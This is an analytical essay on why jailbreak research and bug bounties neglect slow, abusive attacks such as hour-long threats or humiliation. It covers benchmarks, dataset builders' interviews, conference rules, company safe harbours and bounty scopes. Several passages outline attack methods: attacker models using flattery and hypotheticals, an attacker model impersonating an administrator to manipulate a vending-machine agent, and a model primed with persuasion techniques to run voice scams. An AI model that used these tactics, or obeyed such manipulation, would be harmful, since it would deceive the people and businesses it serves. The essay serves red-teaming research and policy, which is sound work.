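Suppose two doctoral students each have an idea for a jailbreak. One has written a program that rewrites a harmful request until a model answers it. The other has noticed that a chatbot will answer harmful requests after an hour of insults. To show that their attacks work in general, both test them on a benchmark, a fixed set of requests that other researchers also use.

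The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark sends 264 requests to each of eight models, for a total of 2,112 tests. A student studying an automated attack can leave a program to run them all. For a student studying whether insults work as an attack, the same number of hour-long conversations would take a year of full-time work. That student would then need another year of polite conversations of the same length to check that the insults made the difference.

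The second student could instead try 20 requests on one model and finish in a week. But reviewers would compare the result with papers that cover hundreds of requests. Nobody could repeat the experiment exactly, because each insult would depend on the model's last reply. A new algorithm is also easier to present as a contribution than insults, which are nothing new.

*Safeguarding large language models*, a 2025 survey, notes that hand-made jailbreaks take considerable manual work, which is itself a reason to automate. At most 38 of the 228 works (17%) in Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review relied entirely on people. Automated attacks can include threats, as those of Zeng and colleagues did, but automation mostly leaves out slow, improvised attacks.

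The usual score can also mislead researchers about which attacks matter, because a jailbreak may succeed in getting an answer that is useless. To measure this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions that they could otherwise answer, such as school maths problems, and then jailbroke them. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

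jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy lost when it is jailbroken, so a drop from 90% of problems right to 45% is a tax of 50%. In the experiments, attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, and the worst cut accuracy by up to 92%. A slow attack that leaves the model's abilities intact could therefore be more dangerous than a fast one with a higher success rate.

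Nobody appears to have measured this tax for threats or humiliation. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks that they describe as spanning "the entire range of attack designs". These include retraining the model, searching for odd strings of characters and translating requests into Swahili, but none is a long conversation typed by a person.

### Twenty-two people who build the tests

Most researchers don't write their own harmful requests from scratch, so the people who build datasets of these requests have a lot of influence. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. The team searched public repositories for red-teaming datasets, ranked their creators and users by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76, starting from the top. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were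 doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews cover universities much better than companies.

Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search problem. The possible prompts are practically endless, and the aim is to find as many varied, successful attacks as possible with reasonable resources. One participant with a background in machine learning was unenthusiastic about papers that merely rewrite prompts, because such work "does not contribute much in terms of technology". By that standard, an hour of insults would contribute even less. This gives researchers a reason to neglect abuse even if they don't find it distasteful.

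Ten of the participants reused existing datasets. Some had little choice at the time, and one picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. Such comparisons are good scientific practice, but reusing a dataset also carries its gaps into the next paper. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely challenged the definitions of harm that came with a dataset, though they did notice other faults. One said that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, listed more than 100 harmful actions but that many were the same action reworded.

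Participants also ranked harms. One concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about a celebrity. This priority is defensible, but the same reasoning could lead researchers to rank bullying lower, since much of it is legal.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the field tends to overlook three things:

- The context in which people use a model. An affectionate message is harmless in a greetings app and dangerous in a romance scam.
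- The type of interaction. Nineteen of the 22 worked on attacks that consist of a single message.
- The kind of user. Participants usually had a general population in mind and seldom asked what might harm teenagers or older people in particular.

Testing only single messages matters most for attacks that use humiliation or sexual coercion, which may need many messages to work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five messages, so researchers can't justify leaving out long conversations by saying they are safe. But a dislike of cruelty can't be the main cause of this omission, because single-message testing also excludes long friendly conversations.

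The interviews were about how people build datasets and what support they need, so someone who had left out sexual requests from embarrassment might not have mentioned it. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, which may limit the attacks they think of. A psychologist who studies abusive relationships would probably suggest different tactics from a specialist in search algorithms.

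One participant's team began a study after seeing anonymous people in an online community discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot. The team collected the discussions and sorted them into six kinds of risk. The subject was offensive enough that they also treated the work as research on hate speech. The study shows that a researcher can find a publishable subject in rough treatment of chatbots by looking at forums before benchmarks.

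### What conferences require

Once a paper is finished, conference reviewers may object to its ethics. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sends some submissions to ethics reviewers, who suggest ways to reduce harm. NeurIPS (2026) describes this process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and the conference rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. The NeurIPS code of ethics covers harm caused during the research and requires fair pay for human participants.

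USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, has changed its rules repeatedly. For 2025 it introduced a policy of making research materials public, along with new ethics guidelines. USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but not to follow the guidelines to the letter. The calls for papers from USENIX for 2026 and from USENIX for 2027 differ in several ways:

| Subject | 2026 conference | 2027 conference |
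|---|---|---|
| Appendix on ethics | Required | Strongly encouraged |
| Appendix on research materials | Required | Required |
| Deadline for prompts, code and data | With the paper | Three days after the paper |
| Reasons for keeping materials private | Include preventing misuse before defences are in place | Include "adversarial risk" |
| Papers that repeat earlier studies | Invited as a special category | No longer a category |

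The 2026 rules were a big change from 2024, when most of the papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues read did not discuss ethics. Authors had to analyse how their work might affect the people involved, or justify another approach, in an appendix of up to one page. They also had to declare that they believed the research was ethical. The conference could reject a paper unread if its statement was missing or inadequate.

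These rules are a weak explanation for any neglect of threats. They mainly concern harm to people, and writing a page of explanation takes little work compared with hundreds of hours of testing. USENIX also lists harassment and abuse among the topics it wants papers on. Stricter standards could still put some people off. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that a paper on the subject acknowledges this. A student can't know how a reviewer will react to a study of humiliation, and may choose a safer topic.

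The rules on sharing materials may discourage abusive attacks more than the rules on ethics do. An automated attack is shared as code, which looks much the same whether the attack flatters the model or threatens it. A manual attack is most naturally recorded as a transcript, so a student who had spent weeks bullying a chatbot would have to publish pages of abuse under their own name or explain why not. According to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper that breaks the sharing policy faces immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. The policy's exceptions would probably cover a dangerous transcript but not a merely embarrassing one.

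### What authors withhold

Researchers who withhold prompts usually want to keep people from copying them. A prompt that works today may keep working until the developer finds a defence, and anyone who can paste text can use it. But without the prompts, other researchers can't repeat the experiment, check the scoring or see which attacks it left out.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had language models jailbreak other models. Their August 2025 preprint included the attackers' instructions, all the harmful requests and an example conversation. They withheld all three from the journal version, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), and offered to share materials with researchers on reasonable request.

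The journal version left out the attackers' instructions because of the risk of misuse, which is a good reason when a method needs little more than a page of instructions. But the preprint had already made them public, so leaving them out gave limited protection. Readers also need the instructions to interpret the results. The journal version reports that the attackers' tactics largely matched those suggested in their instructions, but only the preprint shows that the suggestions included flattery and not threats. Someone who read only the journal version could easily conclude that the attackers had come to prefer flattery on their own.

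Sharing on request is a reasonable compromise, but it relies on authors to decide who counts as a researcher and to keep answering emails for years. The 2027 USENIX rules also let authors give private materials to reviewers in confidence, which helps the reviewers check the paper but doesn't help researchers who want to build on it later. Losing the category for repeat studies will make this worse for anyone who wants to rerun an old comparison of threats and flattery on current models.

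Authors could name each attack style and report how often it was tried and how often it worked, while keeping the exact wording private. This would show whether anyone had tried threats, without releasing a working attack. Researchers could also test abusive styles with the method of Nikolić and colleagues, by training a model to refuse arithmetic and then checking whether humiliation makes it do sums. The abuse might still be unpleasant to write, but neither the request nor the answer would help a criminal, and the team could check every answer against the right one.

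Testing the abuse on arithmetic wouldn't remove every risk, because a transcript that works for arithmetic might also work for a scam script. It would still be an easy first test, though success wouldn't prove that the same abuse defeats safeguards against scams, which a developer may have trained much more thoroughly.

### Four attacker models and what they were told

The experiment shows how a choice made by researchers can look like one made by a machine. Hagendorff and colleagues used four attacker models, all "reasoning" models that work through a problem in a hidden draft before they reply. Each attacker received a harmful request, advice on dealing with refusals and a list of suggested tactics. It then had ten messages, without human intervention, to get an answer from one of nine target models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

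There were 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons. Every attacker tried every request on every target, so the attackers sent 25,200 messages in total.

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote a new list of requests because they found existing benchmarks full of repetitive, nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable items. They deliberately excluded those benchmarks' requests about child sexual abuse, describing them only as "problematic". Their reasons may have been legal, ethical or both. The list also has no category for harassment, hate or sexual content. But it includes requests about torture and suicide, so a general aversion to unpleasant subjects wouldn't explain the omissions.

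GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini and Grok were also among the nine targets, so they sometimes scored their own answers. For 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%), at least one answer got the top score. This result is less alarming than it sounds because each request had 360 chances to succeed (four attackers × nine targets × ten messages). The share of individual answers that got the top score was much lower, ranging from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

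Results also varied widely between targets. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests at some point, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so for two (2.86%). When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, average scores were very low, so the conversations did make the models more likely to help.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four attackers, then labelled the tactics in each message. A message could have several labels. Flattery or friendly rapport appeared in 84.75% of the attack messages, an educational or research purpose in 68.56%, and a hypothetical situation in 65.67%.

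Threats were one of the ten labels, covering clear intimidation or talk of harmful consequences if the target refused. Both versions of the paper give figures in the text for only four of the ten tactics, and threats are not among them. Their share appears only as a bar in a chart. It was probably above zero, because the researchers drew up most of the labels by reading the conversations.

Even an exact figure would be little evidence of whether threats work. The instructions recommended flattery by name, mentioned urgency and manipulation, and allowed other tactics, but didn't suggest threats. Hagendorff and colleagues report that the attackers showed little creativity beyond these suggestions. When the researchers gave only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers didn't seem able to do it. The figure of 84.75% measures how often the attackers used flattery, not how often it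 succeeded, so it mostly shows that they followed their instructions.

The labels could also miss pressure that builds slowly. The labelling model processed each message separately, so it would not detect blame that accumulated over several fairly mild messages.

Researchers could find out more by giving one group of attacker models the original suggestions and another group the same text with threats in place of flattery. This would require changing only a few lines of the instructions and would cost far less than hiring people to type insults. The test might still understate what a person could do if the attacker models made weak threats.

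Ethical concern affected how the team scored the answers, but not which attacks they studied. They decided against having people rate all 25,200 answers, because the amount of disturbing and violent material would have made this "ethically inappropriate". They used models instead. The three team members also rated 100 answers themselves, and their scores closely matched those of the models.

### Attackers that refuse

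A request to write a jailbreak is itself harmful, so an attacker model's instructions can conflict with its safety training. The four attacker models in the experiment handled this conflict differently.

| Attacker | Requests with a top-scoring answer, out of 70 | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | Withdrew after a success, sometimes citing ethics, or summarised the answers |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | Kept asking for more detail |
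| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | Thanked the target and stopped |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | Revealed its tactics, or started defending against a jailbreak |

DeepSeek-R1 withdrew despite instructions not to refuse. The withdrawals came after the attack had worked, so they mostly reduced how much harmful detail the attackers collected. They are weaker evidence that the attackers avoided particular tactics earlier in the attack.

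Automated attacks can also fail because the attacking model refuses to write them. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to rewrite requests so that they fool a defender, while training the defender to resist. The safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so the team used a version with its refusals removed. In their other experiments, the attacker was an ordinary Qwen model. Zeng and colleagues had also run into refusals, as had Feffer and colleagues when they left their attacker's reasoning mode on.

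These refusals were easy to notice because they stopped the work. A model that writes most kinds of attack but avoids ugly ones would be harder to notice. If asked to frighten another model, it might write a polite warning instead of a threat, and a researcher who read only the success rates would see a low success rate for threats.

Training can preserve such a preference even when nobody intends it. In the method of Paulus and colleagues, the attacker's goal is to maximise

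R(x) − β log [ρ(x) ÷ ρ₀(x)]

Here x is an attack, R(x) is the reward for it, ρ(x) is the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and ρ₀(x) is the probability that the original model would have written it. The second term penalizes drift from the original model to keep the attacks readable, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Against a fixed defender, the best ρ(x) is proportional to ρ₀(x) exp(R(x)/β).

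Suppose, for example, that the original model writes flattering attacks 200 times as often as threatening ones, and both earn the same reward. After ideal training, the attacker will still flatter 200 times as often. For threats to become equally common, their reward would have to be higher by β × ln 200, or about 5.3β. If β is 0.1 and rewards run from 0 to 1, that is a gap of 0.53, more than half the possible range.

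Removing refusals may not solve this problem. A model without them will write a threat when asked, but may still default to a friendly tone when it can choose its own tactics. The attacker of Paulus and colleagues also writes only a single message, so no training could teach it to gradually overcome a model's resistance over an hour.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3 as an attacker, partly because its weak safety training made refusals unlikely. It drew only four top-scoring answers from 900 attempts. Willingness to attack was therefore not enough, although DeepSeek-V3 also lacked the reasoning abilities of the other four attackers. Nobody seems to have published a better test, which would run the same model with and without refusal training, let both versions choose their tactics, and count the threats each makes.

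Outsiders may find it harder to get the best tools for such a test. Hagendorff and colleagues urge developers to stop their models from acting as jailbreak agents. This would hinder criminals, but it would also make public models refuse more often when academics want to use them as attackers. Companies can use internal models that don't refuse. Academics can remove the refusals from an open model, as Paulus and colleagues' choice of Llama shows, but not from a closed one.

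### GPT-Red and the plausible user

OpenAI has built an attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing against a changing set of defenders. OpenAI put about as much computing power into it as into the final training of its recent main models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It is very good at deception. In one test, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and it also got the agent to cancel another customer's order.

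GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human competitors had on a set of prompt-injection scenarios from a public competition. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Few researchers seem likely to neglect deception out of distaste when a company has invested this much in automating it.

GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, on topics such as self-harm, illegal advice and biological, chemical and computer attacks. For these, Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop the attacker from earning rewards by cheating. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The other rejects attacks that "do not resemble plausible user conversations".

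The second filter is sensible because an attack that no user would send does little to help protect a product. Its effect on abusive prompts depends on its standard for plausibility. In the study of 777,000 English conversations, real users insulted and threatened chatbots. A filter based on such conversations should let threats through, but one that relies on a safety-trained model to predict what a typical user would write might reject an hour of humiliation as unrealistic, because the model has learned to produce polite and reasonable text.

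OpenAI could check this fairly easily by running the filter on real abusive conversations and on polite ones of the same length, then comparing the rejection rates. If the filter rejected 40% of the abusive conversations and 5% of the polite ones, it would be removing a style of attack that people use. Until someone runs such a test, the filter is only a possible cause of a blind spot.

Refusals are less likely to limit GPT-Red than to limit smaller attackers. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" attacker, a model without the usual training to refuse. The full version started from GPT-5.5, and a refusal would earn it no reward, so training should have discouraged refusals. But this kind of training can only strengthen tactics that the attacker tries. If GPT-5.5 almost never threatened a defender, GPT-Red had little chance to learn whether threats work.

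Training against several defenders should help. When Wallace and colleagues used only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With a more varied group, it searched for each defender's particular weaknesses. If one of those defenders had been especially vulnerable to threats, training would have favored threats, provided that GPT-Red ever tried one.

Gaps in an automated attacker's range matter more once a company trains its defences on the attacks it produces. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts in one class of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6, after training with GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%. Some protection extended to whole classes of prompt injection that the team held back from training, with GPT-5.6 resisting more than half of the attempts in each. Nobody knows whether it would extend to humiliation, which differs from the training attacks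 much more than prompt injections differ from each other.

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several messages, and that they plan to expand both. They also found that its tactics are highly controllable with a few examples or general guidance. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to test threats could therefore probably get GPT-Red to write them, without typing any of the abuse themselves.

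## Company rules, bounties and priorities

An academic who wants to threaten ChatGPT usually needs an OpenAI account, which means accepting the company's terms of service. These include a list of forbidden uses, and OpenAI can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules, or even sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that at least six companies banned jailbreaks and similar attacks in their terms: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney. The companies aim these bans at criminals, but red teamers have to imitate criminals to find out what they could do.

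### Suspended accounts

Longpre and his co-authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell whether threats or sexual material led to any of the suspensions.

An artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator plagiarized existing work lost his account repeatedly, without a refund. He opened new accounts and finished the project, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

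The same document describes a research team that reported no trouble testing jailbreaks on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. But the team limited its test of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, to a small experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspensions. Testing sustained abuse could be especially likely to lead to suspensions, because it takes many messages and, unlike a cipher, these are easy for a company's monitoring to read.

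Longpre and colleagues believe that fear of suspension also affects which attacks people study. They write that researchers might choose "more benign prompt attacks" over offensive or dangerous ones, for example by testing text instead of more provocative images. This would suggest that the rules have created a blind spot, but the evidence is thin. It comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, with no count of abandoned studies. The discussions left out people whom the rules had deterred altogether, so the true effect could be larger. The motive would be fear of repercussions rather than distaste for the attack.

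Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading a model and running it on their own computers, where nobody can suspend them. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason so much red teaming used Meta's Llama 2. Terms of service therefore can't explain why nobody has properly tested how an open model responds to an hour of humiliation, though they may explain a lack of such tests on closed models, which most people use and which could respond differently.

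### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two protections to people who test their models in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue them, and the second is a technical safe harbour, a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and to reinstate any that were wrongly suspended. The technical promise matters because a company can end a study by closing the researcher's account, without suing anyone.

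In return, testers would report faults promptly, stay out of other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Existing protections mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. The proposal would extend them to any model output that a usage policy forbids, including harassment and scam scripts.

Criminals could not gain the legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the proposal would cover only people whose conduct had followed the rules. Universities or other independent bodies could also vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, or companies could let suspended researchers appeal. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so tests for child abuse images would remain as risky as before.

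OpenAI expanded its safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith. In May 2026, Anthropic still offered its safe harbour only to people who met that standard "in our sole determination".

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its clients can adopt. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, and HackerOne advises clients not to decide alone what counts as good faith. New programmes automatically get HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research, but clients have to switch on the one for AI. As of May 2026, Anthropic had left that setting blank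 in its public programme. HackerOne describes the safe harbour as protection from legal action, so a company could presumably adopt it and still close a tester's account.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally controlled outside research more tightly, and that neither had responded to its request for comment. OpenAI selects a network of outside testers and commissions work from them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. If OpenAI asked one of these testers to attempt sustained abuse in hour-long conversations, the tester could make at most ten attempts a year.

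### The copyright exemption

Some researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and researchers asked it to exempt tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy, such as tests for bias.

The Copyright Office refused the exemption for AI security research in October 2024, but its reasons were more favourable to researchers than the result. It concluded that a jailbreak prompt is unlikely to count as breaking a digital lock, because there was no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. It also concluded that opening a new account after a ban doesn't count. An exemption could backfire by implying that people it didn't cover were breaking the law. An official told IPWatchdog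 (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, disagreed on one point. It thought a prompt that tricked a model into revealing its hidden instructions could break a lock, and it supported an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* warned that other legal gaps remain, because existing protections mostly cover security research. A study of fake intimate images might not qualify.

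Shira Perlmutter, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Office also pointed out that Longpre and colleagues had given no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. Copyright law therefore does not explain missing tests well, and an exemption would still have let companies close accounts. The Office has begun its next round, the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), but new exemptions would not take effect until 2027.

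### What the bounties reward

Companies also steer outsiders with money, because the rules of a bug bounty tell them which faults are worth looking for.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, with a top payment of $7,500 according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in its private biology programme to $50,000 for testers who find a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that works on a whole set of biological questions. Its bounty for ordinary security flaws pays up to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. Google launched a programme for its AI products in October 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* puts the top payment at $20,000 before bonuses.

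| Programme | In scope | Excluded | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, with possible exceptions for direct harm to users | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Other subjects | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in infrastructure and products | Safety problems that are not security flaws | $100,000 |
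| Anthropic, public programme | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers | Not stated in the policy |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking | Other subjects | Not stated in the announcement |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI products, theft of data, help for phishing | Jailbreaks, hate speech and other problems with content | $30,000 |

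Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks in private programmes. In 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as weapons and hacking. A later round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

The advertised prizes for jailbreaks therefore cover weapons and hacking. None of these programmes offers a reward for getting a chatbot to harass someone, pressure an ex-partner for nude pictures or write a scam script. Google's comes closest, with up to $5,000 for "phishing enablement", according to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. But Google excludes problems with content, so this probably refers to product flaws that fraudsters could exploit, not to a chatbot writing their emails.

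OpenAI may make an exception for a fault that leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix. A tester who got usable blackmail letters from ChatGPT by humiliating it could argue for an exception, but would have to do the work before knowing whether OpenAI would pay. OpenAI rules out jailbreaks that only make the model use rude language.

Companies still accept unpaid reports. Anthropic asks people to email details of jailbreaks, and Google encourages reports about content. Companies may also pay for more in private programmes than they advertise. The table shows which discoveries an outsider can expect to be paid for, not everything the companies test.

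### Why a bounty might leave out harassment

A bounty needs a fault that the company can verify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological questions without triggering moderation. Two judges would probably agree on whether a tester had done this, but they might disagree about whether a message was harassment or a harsh joke. A company that paid for every offensive reply could also receive thousands of reports. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said it didn't believe a reward programme was the right way to handle such problems.

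That reason is weaker for scams and blackmail. OpenAI could write five requests for fraud scripts as easily as five questions about biology and judge the answers in much the same way, so companies must have another reason for not offering such a prize.

These rules also affect attack styles, though probably by accident. OpenAI's biology prize depended on the model's answers, so a one-line threat that worked would have earned the same $25,000 as a cipher. But the jailbreak had to be a single prompt in a new conversation, which ruled out attacks that build pressure over many messages.

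Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which suggests why a blackmail letter might rank low. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily attackers could find it

A jailbreak scores zero if it gives attackers nothing new, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

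A similar scale for extortion might give most jailbreaks a zero, because blackmailers have always been able to write their own letters. That score would be reasonable for one letter, but less so for a chatbot that could hold a thousand threatening conversations at once, which no blackmailer could do alone. Anthropic's top score for new capability also covers jailbreaks that greatly speed up an expert's work, so the scale could account for volume if someone adapted it to fraud.

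Scams currently fall mostly outside this system. Anthropic's filters to stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking should block a phishing email that delivers malicious software, but they don't cover fraud that involves no hacking, such as an email asking the victim for a bank transfer. Anthropic says separate filters block some of the subjects these filters leave out, but doesn't say whether fraud is one of them.

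### How Microsoft's team picks its targets

Employees don't need a bounty or a safe harbour, so what they test depends on other factors. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain that the team starts with the real-world harm a product could do and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it.

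The team identifies the harm by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read Base64 doesn't need testing with requests encoded that way. A model could do far more damage summarising patients' records than helping someone write fiction.

This method works backwards from harms and doesn't favour attacks that are pleasant to test. For a companion chatbot popular with teenagers, it should put sexual coercion near the top of the list. But a team has to think of a harm such as sextortion before it can work backwards from it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that thinking of harms is often difficult.

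In one exercise, Microsoft's team tried to get a model to scam people. The testers gave it some persuasion techniques and falsely assured it that nobody would be harmed. They then connected it to speech software so that it could listen to a victim and reply in a natural voice. They published the method in outline. The exercise was a demonstration and doesn't show how many people would have fallen for the scam.

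Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend trying simple attacks first, because real attackers prefer them. They note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on forums far more widely than the strings of odd characters that researchers have studied closely. Following their advice, a tester should type a few threats before running a search program that needs a lot of computing power.

Staff teams can't always follow their own advice because of the operational constraints that *Organization Matters* found in industry. Shortly before a launch, a team might reasonably drop an hour-long attack for 60 one-minute ones, even if nobody minded the insults.

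### One catastrophe or many smaller crimes

Companies can defend these priorities by pointing to the size of the worst outcome. If a jailbreak helped someone start a pandemic, millions of people could die, and no later fix would bring them back. A scam or harassment campaign can ruin a life, but society has ways of catching offenders and compensating some victims. With limited time and money, it makes sense to look first for the fault that could kill the most people.

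Everyday crimes are far more common, though, and their costs add up. Older Americans reported losing $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. If chatbots had helped with a tenth of that, and better red teaming could have prevented 1% of that tenth, the saving would be $4.9 million a year. This is a small share of the total because many scams involve no chatbot or need no jailbreak.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone will use a jailbroken model to kill a million people. That is an average of ten deaths a year. If red teaming cut the risk by 1%, it would save an average of 0.1 lives a year. Valuing a life at $10 million, that benefit is worth $1 million, so testing for scams would do more good. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the benefit of biological testing would rise to $10 million and the ranking would reverse. I made up all these numbers except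 the $4.9 billion, and nobody knows the real chance of catastrophe well enough to say which kind of testing does more good.

The comparison also covers each subject as a whole, but a team has to decide how to spend its next ten hours. Suppose each hour of testing has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault. After 100 hours on biology, there is only about a 0.6% chance that the fault remains undiscovered, and ten more hours would have about a 0.24% chance of finding it. The first ten hours on blackmail would have a 40% chance of finding a fault there. The biological fault would have to be about 170 times as harmful as the blackmail fault to justify the extra time.

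A pandemic could easily be more than 170 times as harmful as a fault that helps blackmailers. Real models also have many faults, and companies keep releasing new models, so the value of further biological testing should fall more slowly than in this example. Severity is therefore a good reason to spend most testing effort on catastrophic risks, but it only weakly supports ignoring blackmail altogether.

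Governments have taken on a little of the neglected work. Britain's AI Security Institute planned to help design the country's scheme for authorised testing. The scheme should help with child abuse images, but it does not help adults facing sextortion.

Severity also depends on what the attacker wants, not on the method of attack. It can justify testing requests for bioweapons before requests for scam scripts, but it gives no reason to test ciphers before cruelty toward the model. Even a company that cared only about preventing pandemics would need to know whether an hour of humiliation could get its model to explain how to cause a pandemic.
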